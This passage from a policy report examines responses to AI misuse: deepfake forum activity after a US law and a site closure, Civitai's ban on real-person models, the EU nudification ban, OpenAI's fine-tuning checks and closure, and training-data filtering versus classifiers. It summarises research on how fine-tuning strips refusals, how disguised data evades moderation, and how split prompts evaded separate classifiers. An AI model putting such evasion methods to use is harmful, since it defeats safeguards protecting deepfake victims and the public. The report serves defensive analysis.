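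To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the study repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the shock had targeted that section. It then ranked all the sections by how much worse the forecast fitted after April 28 than before. If the fakes section ranks first out of 27, the *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
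| Website A, fakes | New posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | New posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | New posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | New posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

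The gap in posts equalled about half of the section's average weekly posts on Website A, a third on 4chan and a little over a tenth on Website B. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest because, with only ten boards to rank, the *p*-value could not have been lower than 0.10. On Website B, some users may just have switched the tag on their posts from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated".

Migration from MrDeepfakes cannot by itself explain increases this large. MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors and about 48,700 posts over its seven years, or roughly 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also gained about 2,600 more newly active contributors than forecast over the 23 weeks, although this count can include the same person again after a two-month break. Some newcomers may previously have only watched videos on MrDeepfakes, and others may have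 had no connection with it.

Another possible cause of the rise is better software. The forecast was based on sections for ordinary pornography, which improvements in AI would not have affected in the same way. Open-source video models were spreading in 2025, and if they made sexual fakes more popular that spring, that growth would have been counted as an effect of the law and the closure. The study is therefore good evidence that activity on these forums did not fall, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the rise.

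The study also cannot separate the effects of the law from those of the closure, because they came a week apart, the counts are weekly, and both could have affected every forum in the study. The closure may even have been a result of the law. Separating their effects would require a forum that only one of them could have affected.

Other events fell in the same period. Activity on Website A began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires sites to assess and reduce the risk from illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the shock back to that deadline, the gap in posts was almost unchanged, at 763 a week. 4chan was also offline because of an incident from April 14 to 25, just before the House vote.

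The law had hardly taken effect when the study ended in September 2025, because platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The researchers saw no sign that any of the forums was taking fakes down. Website A seems to ignore removal requests, and 4chan deletes posts within days anyway, often before a victim could have a request processed. The study therefore measured how people reacted to the law's announcement, and stricter enforcement could have a different effect.

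### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's users share image models and small add-on files, called adapters, that change what a model draws. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 adapters published there by January 2025. Of these, 33,804 (15%) were labelled on Civitai as imitating a real person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 models that imitate real people, mainly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Of the roughly 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% imitated women.

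Civitai already prohibited explicit pictures of real people on its own pages, but it could not control what users made after downloading an adapter. A user can combine an adapter trained on innocent photographs of an actress with a pornographic model on a private computer. Because of this weakness, which open image models share, the adapter library is a better place to intervene than the finished picture.

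The site also let users pay others for custom work through a system called Bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 (6.7%) were for deepfakes of real people, with 289 targeting women and 31 targeting men. The most active fifth of the people requesting deepfakes posted about 56% of those requests.

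Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual. Many of the rest could have been for satire or fan art, but buyers mostly used the bounty system to order adapters, which they could then use for anything. In four cases, the buyer claimed to be the person pictured or that person's spouse. Civitai could not check this, and the person pictured had no way to confirm or deny it.

In August 2024 Civitai prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, but the requests continued. Its warning that only non-sexual images of a real person were allowed was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual requests. The rule's failure is better evidence of weak enforcement than of displacement, because buyers did not have to leave the site.

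Civitai tightened its rules again in April 2025, when it stopped creators from earning money on content featuring real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The next month it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation.

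Users had been able to download the models for years, so the ban could not remove copies they already had. Volunteers organised to save copies, and more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, a general-purpose site for sharing AI software, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Wagner and Cetinic had counted. Users also moved models to other sites, so the other 85% did not necessarily disappear. One of those sites, Tensor.Art, restricted models of celebrities in July 2025, again under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described creators as running out of easy places to host their work.

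Two later studies measured what remained available. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026 and found 23,947 models advertised for uses that such sites prohibit or restrict, most of them sexual. About 12% were still accessible through an archive after their original hosts banned them. Nearly four in five of the harmful models added to the archive in April 2025 arrived on April 24, the day after Civitai announced its stricter rules. So many arrivals on one day suggest that a few people copied the models in bulk. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

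Wang and colleagues labeled 935 of the models as imitations of real people. This figure is not comparable with the earlier study's 33,804, because the two studies identified such models differently. They searched for a short list of keywords, which would miss many adapters that carry only a person's name, while the earlier study used Civitai's internal labels. Nobody seems to have counted these models in the same way before and after the ban.

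Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes from 4chan's Adult Requests board between late January and early March 2026, along with the links shared there. Almost all the links to openly sexual models led to one archive. Of the models shared through it, 63% had been deleted at least once from the site that first hosted them, so the deletions have made little difference to people who know where the archive is.

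The study also suggests that Civitai's ban protects celebrities much more than private people. Making an adapter that imitates a particular person requires a collection of photographs, and 98.6% of the sexual adapters that Cui and colleagues found imitated famous women. Newer methods can turn a single photograph into a nude picture or a short video without an adapter. Private people made up 55.8% of the targets on the board, and requests for fakes of them were almost three times as common as requests for fakes of celebrities. Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research, but part of the difference comes from where researchers looked, since sites such as MrDeepfakes had excluded private people.

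Hugging Face remains a weak point. In July 2026, AI Forensics reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes, including some that run on its own cloud service (Engadget, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*). Users don't need a powerful computer to run a tool in the cloud, so moving from Civitai to Hugging Face could make some abuse easier than before.

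### What the EU ban forbids

The EU ban applies to the systems that make the images. It was not in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added the ban in 2026, after Grok users had posted large numbers of sexualised pictures on X. The amendment entered into force on July 27, and the ban began to apply on December 2.

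Article 5 of the act, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits marketing, deploying or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. The exception is when the person's consent is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A separate point covers child sexual abuse material.

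The law is narrower than these words alone suggest, since they could cover any system able to produce such a picture. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it bans a system if making such material is its intended purpose, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". A nudifier app is therefore illegal because of its purpose, while a general-purpose image editor is illegal only if its safeguards are inadequate. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) draws the same distinction in its summary of the May agreement. The ban also covers people who use a system to make these images.

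A ban on every system that can produce a nude fake would have left a company such as OpenAI with little choice but to stop its image editor from editing photographs of people, because no filter catches every unsafe image. Even ChatGPT Images 2.5 let through an unsafe picture for about 0.5% of hostile sexual prompts. Such a ban would also have stopped people from using the editor to try on clothes or restore family photographs.

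The EU rule allows a provider to keep the feature and filter it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The word "reproducible" suggests that one freak result would not make an editor illegal, but a bypass that works repeatedly could, especially once the provider knows about it. A provider should therefore show that it looks for repeatable failures and fixes them, rather than rely on a good average score.

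Consent is harder to handle because an image editor cannot be used to verify it from a photograph. For example, a surgeon may lawfully show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction, but only if she has explicitly agreed. The safest policy for a general-purpose product is to refuse every nude or sexually explicit edit of a real person, including the user. Providers of specialised medical software could ask for proof of consent and serve only clinics they have checked.

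The ban also leaves out much of what made Grok notorious. Agence Europe, citing sources, reported that the agreed text limits intimate parts to a list that includes the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A realistic picture of a classmate in a bikini would usually fall outside the ban. A company that wants to prevent this kind of humiliation has to set a stricter rule than the law requires.

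Developers of open models face the most uncertainty, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. In April, during the negotiations, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take proper precautions, including open-source ones, should not be liable when third parties misuse their systems. The safeguards test partly reflects this position, but it is unclear whether a filter that users can switch off counts as adequate. If it doesn't, a developer may have to remove the model's ability to produce the banned content, and further training can restore much of what the developer removes.

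### Penalties and the first days of enforcement

Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can submit complaints or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, so providers have to comply before the guidance is final.

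The Commission first questioned the companies that lead users to the apps. On December 2 it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. It asked how they had assessed the risks and what they were doing to keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Starting there is sensible because a few large companies with offices in Europe are easier to supervise than many small app makers who may be anonymous or abroad.

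A day after the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is far too soon to judge the law, but it shows that these sites did not withdraw voluntarily. The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems that the act prohibits within the EU, so a European developer might lose its customers at home and keep selling elsewhere. EDRi also criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban through an amendment when the act already had a procedure for adding prohibitions.

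Engadget reported in July that Britain has also taken steps against nudifying apps. The Online Safety Act, already in force at the time, mainly targets services that host or spread illegal material. Hawkins and colleagues note that critics had faulted it for regulating the spread of deepfakes but not their creation.

### Does easy access matter if abusers can move?

The displacement findings seem to support companies that see no point in withholding a feature their rivals offer. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found more activity on other forums after MrDeepfakes closed, and an archive kept copies of models that Civitai and other sites had deleted. They compare this with what followed two 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites closed within weeks, and advertisements on offshore sites increased within months.

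But a study of the places people move to leaves out the people who gave up. Everyone who posts on a forum for sexual fakes has already found it and decided to take part. A schoolboy who would press an "edit" button in an app he uses every day may never look for such a forum. Publicity and a convenient button raised Grok's daily output of pictures fourteenfold within days, which shows how large this casual group can be.

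The requests on 4chan suggest that the tools are not equally easy for everyone to use, since few people would have asked if they could all have made the picture in seconds. According to Cui and colleagues, people who ask a stranger for a fake generally lack the skills to make one, and they then have to wait for someone to agree. A small group of producers makes much of the content, and the most prolific made 780 of the 24,105 items. These volunteers weaken the protection that difficulty provides, because a requester with no skill can still get a fake of a coworker for free.

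The break-even formula depends on *d*, the fraction of refused abusers who succeed elsewhere. Suppose that a mass-market app turns away 100 committed abusers and 900 casual ones, and that 90% of the committed group but only 30% of the casual group find another tool. Then 360 of the 1,000 succeed, and *d* is 0.36. A researcher who studied only the committed group would estimate it at 0.9. In the earlier photo-editing example, withholding would be better if an abusive picture did more harm than about 38,600 ordinary edits did good when *d* is 0.36, or about 247,000 when *d* is 0.9. The correct value would be higher than 0.36 if committed abusers make more pictures each, or do more damage with them, than casual ones.

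The argument from convenience is limited because nudifier apps are convenient too, and some charge as little as six cents an image, according to Cui and colleagues. While such apps are easy to find, a casual user whom ChatGPT refuses can easily switch to one, so *d* could be high even for schoolchildren. Closing the apps, or at least removing them from app stores and search results, would therefore make each large company's own restrictions more effective.

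App stores and search engines have the data to test this. They could compare downloads of nudifier apps and searches for them in the months before and after December 2, in Europe and in countries without a ban. A large fall in Europe, without a matching rise in visits to websites offering the same service, would be much stronger evidence of less abuse than any count from a forum.

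## Fine-tuning access: OpenAI's checks and the closing of the service

In August 2023 OpenAI began offering fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which let customers train a copy of the model on their own examples. The company relied on filters and tests to stop abuse. In May 2026 it began closing the service to all customers, a decision it did not link to abuse.

### How further training weakens refusals

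In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the customer uploads a file of prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists several advantages over writing a better prompt. A customer can provide more examples than would fit in a single request, or train a small, cheap model to do one job very well. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy suited them. OpenAI reported that this shortened Indeed's prompts by 80% and helped the site increase the messages it sent from under a million a month to about 20 million.

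A model's refusals also come from training, so more training can undo them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open Llama models. Stanford University's research institute HAI (2024) summarised the study for policymakers. Training on ten explicitly harmful examples was enough to override many of the safeguards in both, and cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The altered models then complied with harmful requests on subjects the examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that the training had removed the refusals without teaching the models anything new.

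A filter can spot ten openly harmful examples, but the researchers got a similar result with 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. Requiring larger files would not solve the problem either, because a customer could pad them with harmless examples.

Customers can also make a model less safe by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on common, harmless datasets reduced safety too, though to a lesser extent. A provider that finds a customer's model has become less safe therefore can't assume the customer intended it.

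### What a provider can check

A provider can begin by vetting the customer, but vetting does not check what is in the training file, and an approved company may have a dishonest employee.

OpenAI next checks the training data and rejects a file if too many of its examples break the usage policies. Microsoft, which runs its own fine-tuning service, also screens the data and does not charge for a job that fails the screening. Screening works well against openly harmful examples, but it can miss harm that no single example reveals.

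*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better filter of the same kind cannot close this gap. If every training example and every later exchange is acceptable by itself, checking them one at a time gives no reason to block any of them, even if together they convey something harmful. The argument does not rule out checks that look for patterns across many items, but these are harder to build. In the researchers' tests on OpenAI's service, the altered models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, and such answers are less useful to an abuser than full written instructions.

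The provider can also test the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes an assessment in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from use and tells the customer which category was responsible. Because this test examines the model's behaviour, it can detect a weakened model even when the training data looked harmless, though it misses harmful behaviour that appears only in situations the test doesn't include.

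Test results can also vary for reasons unrelated to safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 versions of fine-tuned models and found that safety measurements were inconsistent. A model close to the pass mark might therefore pass one time and fail another.

The provider can still filter the altered model's outputs and ban abusers, but once the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, the filters have more harmful outputs to catch. Filters that judge each exchange separately also have the weakness that Davies and colleagues describe.

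Banning an account that serves many people can cut all of them off for one person's violation. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced a label that lets companies building on Gemini attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users. Google can then trace a violation to one person and is less likely to punish the whole project.

### An auditor that combines the checks

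Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI system in place of a human investigator. It could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers trained eight abusive models and five honest ones through OpenAI's service. All eight abusive models had got past OpenAI's existing defences, but the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so this does not mean the defences were useless. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of abusive models and 100 of honest ones for each set. The table shows how often the system caught the abusive models at three false positive rates.

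| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard harm test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the harm test to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data alone or running a standard test alone caught less than a quarter of the abuse at a 1% false positive rate. Combining them worked much better, because the auditor could use clues in the data to decide what to test.

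The headline recall of 56.2% depends on tolerating a 1% false positive rate, which is one false alarm in only 100 audits of honest models. If the provider tolerated none, recall with all the tools would fall to 6.2%. The smaller set of tools in the fourth row reached 45.3% with no false alarms, so it may be the better choice in practice.

Even so, a 1% false positive rate would be easier to manage here than in an image generator. OpenAI said that customers of its fine-tuning service had trained hundreds of thousands of models. If there were 300,000 and one in a thousand was abusive, the auditor would catch about 169 of the 300 abusive models and wrongly flag about 3,000 legitimate ones. Only about 5% of its flags would be correct, but a modest team could review the roughly 3,200 flagged jobs. Reviewing 1% of DALL·E's output in late 2022 would have meant checking about 40,000 images a day.

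Recall against an informed abuser would probably be lower than 56.2%, which is an average over eight kinds of attack. The auditor caught every kind at least some of the time, but an abuser who knew which kind it missed most often would choose that one. But some of the false alarms were partly justified, because the auditor had found real weaknesses that well-intentioned training had accidentally caused.

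### Making refusals harder to remove

Other researchers have tried to protect the model without identifying the abuser. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups these defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning.

A provider can prepare the model before any customer trains it, so that harmful examples have less effect. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two such methods. The provider hardens one model and offers it to every customer, without having to read their data or slow the finished model down.

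During training, software can reduce the influence of examples that seem harmful. *Antibody* (2026) describes the provider's problem as doing this without making the model worse at the customer's legitimate task. After training, a provider can try to repair a damaged model without starting again. Both approaches could serve honest customers better than a rejection, because the fine-tuning job still goes ahead.

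It is uncertain how long the protection lasts. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some earlier defences had failed by the fifth pass through the training data, while its own method held for 50 passes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examined defences on published weights, where the attacker chooses the data, settings and amount of training, and found that the defences weaken as training continues. The provider of a hosted service can limit the number of passes, so a defence that fails on the fifth might be good enough if the service allows only three. It is unclear which commercial services, if any, use these defences.

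### The closure

OpenAI announced the end of self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and is closing it in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never used the service can no longer join |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not run a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| October 23, 2026 | OpenAI removes tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
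| January 6, 2027 | No customer can start a new training job |
| January 14, 2027 | OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI said that existing tuned models would keep working until it retired the models they were based on. On October 14 it announced a shutdown planned for January 14, so a customer who trains a model on January 6 will be able to use it for only about eight days. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through the sales team.

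*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting was now cheaper and faster. As a result, it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A developer in a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected that OpenAI also wanted to save computing power.

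OpenAI's stated reasons for closing the service concern the product, not safety. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, with exceptions for specialised variants and for safety or compliance problems. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 but did not say that either exception applied. Any effect of the closure on misuse is therefore incidental. In terms of the break-even formula, OpenAI argued that the value of legitimate use had fallen, not that the harm was too great or that its filters missed too much.

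Closing the service will probably reduce misuse only slightly, if at all. In 2026 the self-serve service covered models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini, but not GPT-5 or its successors. Ordinary customers already could not fine-tune OpenAI's most capable models, and that restriction probably did more to limit serious harm than the closure will. OpenAI has published no count of abusive training jobs, so there is no baseline for measuring a change.

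### What developers lost

OpenAI's explanation probably holds for many customers. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted by Sawers, said fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. OpenAI had taken a different view in a 2025 business guide, which compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

Some developers say prompts can't replace their fine-tuned models. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one described using a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters. Prompts and retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents with each request, had not given the characters a consistent personality. Another worried about losing accuracy in a specialised profession. In the thread about the wind-down, a developer with tuned models asked whether the money and computing time had been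 wasted. These few posts show the kinds of loss the closure caused, but not how many customers it affected.

The training data keeps some of its value because a customer can use it with another company's model. The customer still has to pay for new training and test the result again.

### Jobs that failed at the safety checks

Honest customers had also lost time and money while the service was fully open. Developers complained that OpenAI rejected training files that its public moderation tool had passed. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one developer had checked every entry at a very sensitive setting and said that the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* contains a similar complaint.

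Outsiders can't tell whether these files were harmless. OpenAI had good reason to use a stricter check than its public tool, since researchers had shown in 2023 that such tools could miss dangerous training data. It also had reason not to explain each rejection in detail, because an abuser could use the explanation to revise the file. Without a detailed explanation, however, honest customers had to guess what to change.

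The test of the finished model sometimes malfunctioned. In October 2025, several developers reported in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* that their jobs had failed or stalled at this stage, and were told that OpenAI had released a fix. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a dataset that passed and later failed with the same settings.

The problem returned in 2026. A February log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows 47 minutes of training, followed by more than 40 minutes of attempts to run the safety test. The job then failed because of an internal error. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* describes the same problem in three runs on two models in May.

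These failures were not false positives, because the test never produced a result. They still blocked the customer's model, though, and a provider that counts only wrongful rejections would leave them out. Blocking a model when its safety test breaks down is the cautious choice, but it means that an unreliable test can block honest customers.

Microsoft's filter obstructed legitimate work in another way. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote that the service had rejected a training file containing 70 violent examples needed to build a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its finished models, but this approval did not cover the check on training data. A provider could avoid such cases by applying a customer's approval at every stage.

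### What researchers lost

Researchers used OpenAI's service to study how training changes a model's behaviour. Egler and colleagues trained all 13 of their models there, and the 2023 study used it to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama. Researchers can continue this work on open models, whose parameters they can also inspect. But they will no longer be able to use the self-serve platform to check whether their findings apply to OpenAI's models.

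One such subject is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on mildly harmful material in one field makes it behave badly in many others. A company could cause this by accident, so it matters to honest customers as well as to people trying to stop abuse. OpenAI could have kept the service open to vetted researchers at little risk, but its timeline includes no exception for them.

### Other services and open weights

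Other companies still offer fine-tuning, usually of smaller or older models. Google made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, but did not list it among the features of the Gemini 4 models it released that month. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's own models, including Nova 2 Lite, as available for fine-tuning.

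Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku, then its fastest model, available for fine-tuning through Amazon in 2024 (*Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Sawers reported in May 2026 that Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Claude. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists an August shutdown date for the standard Claude 3 Haiku model on Google's platform, but Amazon sets its own retirement dates.

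Restricting fine-tuning to weaker models limits the harm an altered model can do while preserving many routine uses, such as sorting documents. The companies may also restrict it for other reasons, including the expense of running many versions of a large model.

OpenAI's customers may not be able to move to the same model elsewhere. In February 2026, Microsoft promised to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running until March 31, 2027, well after OpenAI's shutdown date. But customers had to start fine-tuning those models with Microsoft by March 31, 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI announced the closing of its fine-tuning service.

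Moving to another closed model carries the same risk of losing access later. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a developer who was relying on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google planned to shut down in June 2026. At the time, Google offered no fine-tuning for the newer Gemini 3 models.

Open weights avoid this problem because the customer can keep a copy. Customers without suitable computers can pay a cloud company to train an open model. Microsoft offers this for versions of Ministral and Qwen3, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a similar service for models such as Llama 3.1. Since February 2026 Amazon has let developers fine-tune open models through interfaces compatible with OpenAI's, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. This should reduce the work of moving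 from OpenAI.

A cloud company that trains an open model for a customer can still check the customer and the data. An abuser can avoid those checks by downloading the model and training it privately, as many people already do with image models. This takes more skill than uploading a file to OpenAI, so the closure may stop some casual abusers. But anyone who can disguise training data well enough to pass OpenAI's checks can probably also train an open model, and would no longer need to disguise the data.

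## Dangerous knowledge in text models: removed from training or caught by classifiers

Further training can remove a language model's refusals, so refusals are a weak defence when the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer can instead leave the relevant material out of the training data. Alternatively, it can include the material, use classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and relax those classifiers for verified users.

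### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights it published the following month. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, so Moonshot tried to limit misuse by changing what the model learned.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

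Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
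| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at these tasks than its predecessor, K3, because the removal took away only about a sixth of the 57 points that the full version had gained.

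Moonshot's stated goal was the modest one of not extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to just below it. An abuser gains little from the difference, since both models are good at the task and DeepSeek's is also free to download.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on three new simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June, though neither model completed the hardest network. This confirms that the released model is a capable attacker, but it doesn't measure what the removal achieved. To measure that, an outside tester would also need the version trained on everything. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi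 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that AISI and its American counterpart had already assessed K3, so Moonshot could ask them to compare both versions of its successor.

### Why the skill survived

Much of hacking is ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, try something, study the error and try again. A model practises all of these steps when it learns to repair software. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company used far more computing power to train K3.1 Pro than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. The model's general problem-solving could therefore make up for many gaps in its training on attacks.

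Moonshot's test also gave the model much of the information it might otherwise need to remember. A real attacker can do the same by supplying source code or a published description of a flaw.

The removal also started late, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. No filter finds everything, particularly in code, where a programmer's note about fixing a memory error teaches both how to write safe software and how to attack unsafe software.

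Moonshot's figures don't separate these causes. Training a new model from scratch without the security material would show how much K3.1 Pro inherited from K3, but it would be very expensive. Users can try to train the missing skill back into the published model, as they do with image models trained on filtered pictures.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

Biological weapons are probably a better target for training-data filtering, because making them depends more on specialised facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. Researchers have tested such filtering by training models from scratch with and without the dangerous material.

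In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. A check that needed little computation picked out suspicious documents for closer inspection. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower on tests used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

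The effect also lasted through further training. The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 3,000 books. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. Refusals are much weaker protection because ten examples can override them.

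The main weakness of filtering the training data was that the model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or the model found it through a search tool. An abuser who already has the right documents can ask the model to explain them. Filtering therefore protects best when the material is hard to find.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues report that filtering this material out of the training data lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, which makes it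 hard to predict the effect on a much more capable one.

Both results come from experiments on research models. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may infer more from the harmless biology left in its training data. Average scores on unrelated subjects are also a poor measure of how filtering affects the honest users it could hurt most, such as vaccine researchers, who may need the papers that the filter removed.

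### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic lets its models learn about dangerous subjects and uses separate software, called Constitutional Classifiers, to check users' questions and the models' answers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what is allowed. For example, a user may get help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

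In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic describes using these rules to generate many artificial examples, both harmful and harmless, and training classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, it can change the rules and generate new examples. The first version had an input filter that checked the prompt and an output filter that checked the answer as the model produced it.

Because the two filters in that design worked separately, testers found ways to make a prompt and an answer each look harmless when the two together were not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt. The new classifier more than halved the rate of serious failures but needed 50% more computing power than the older pair.

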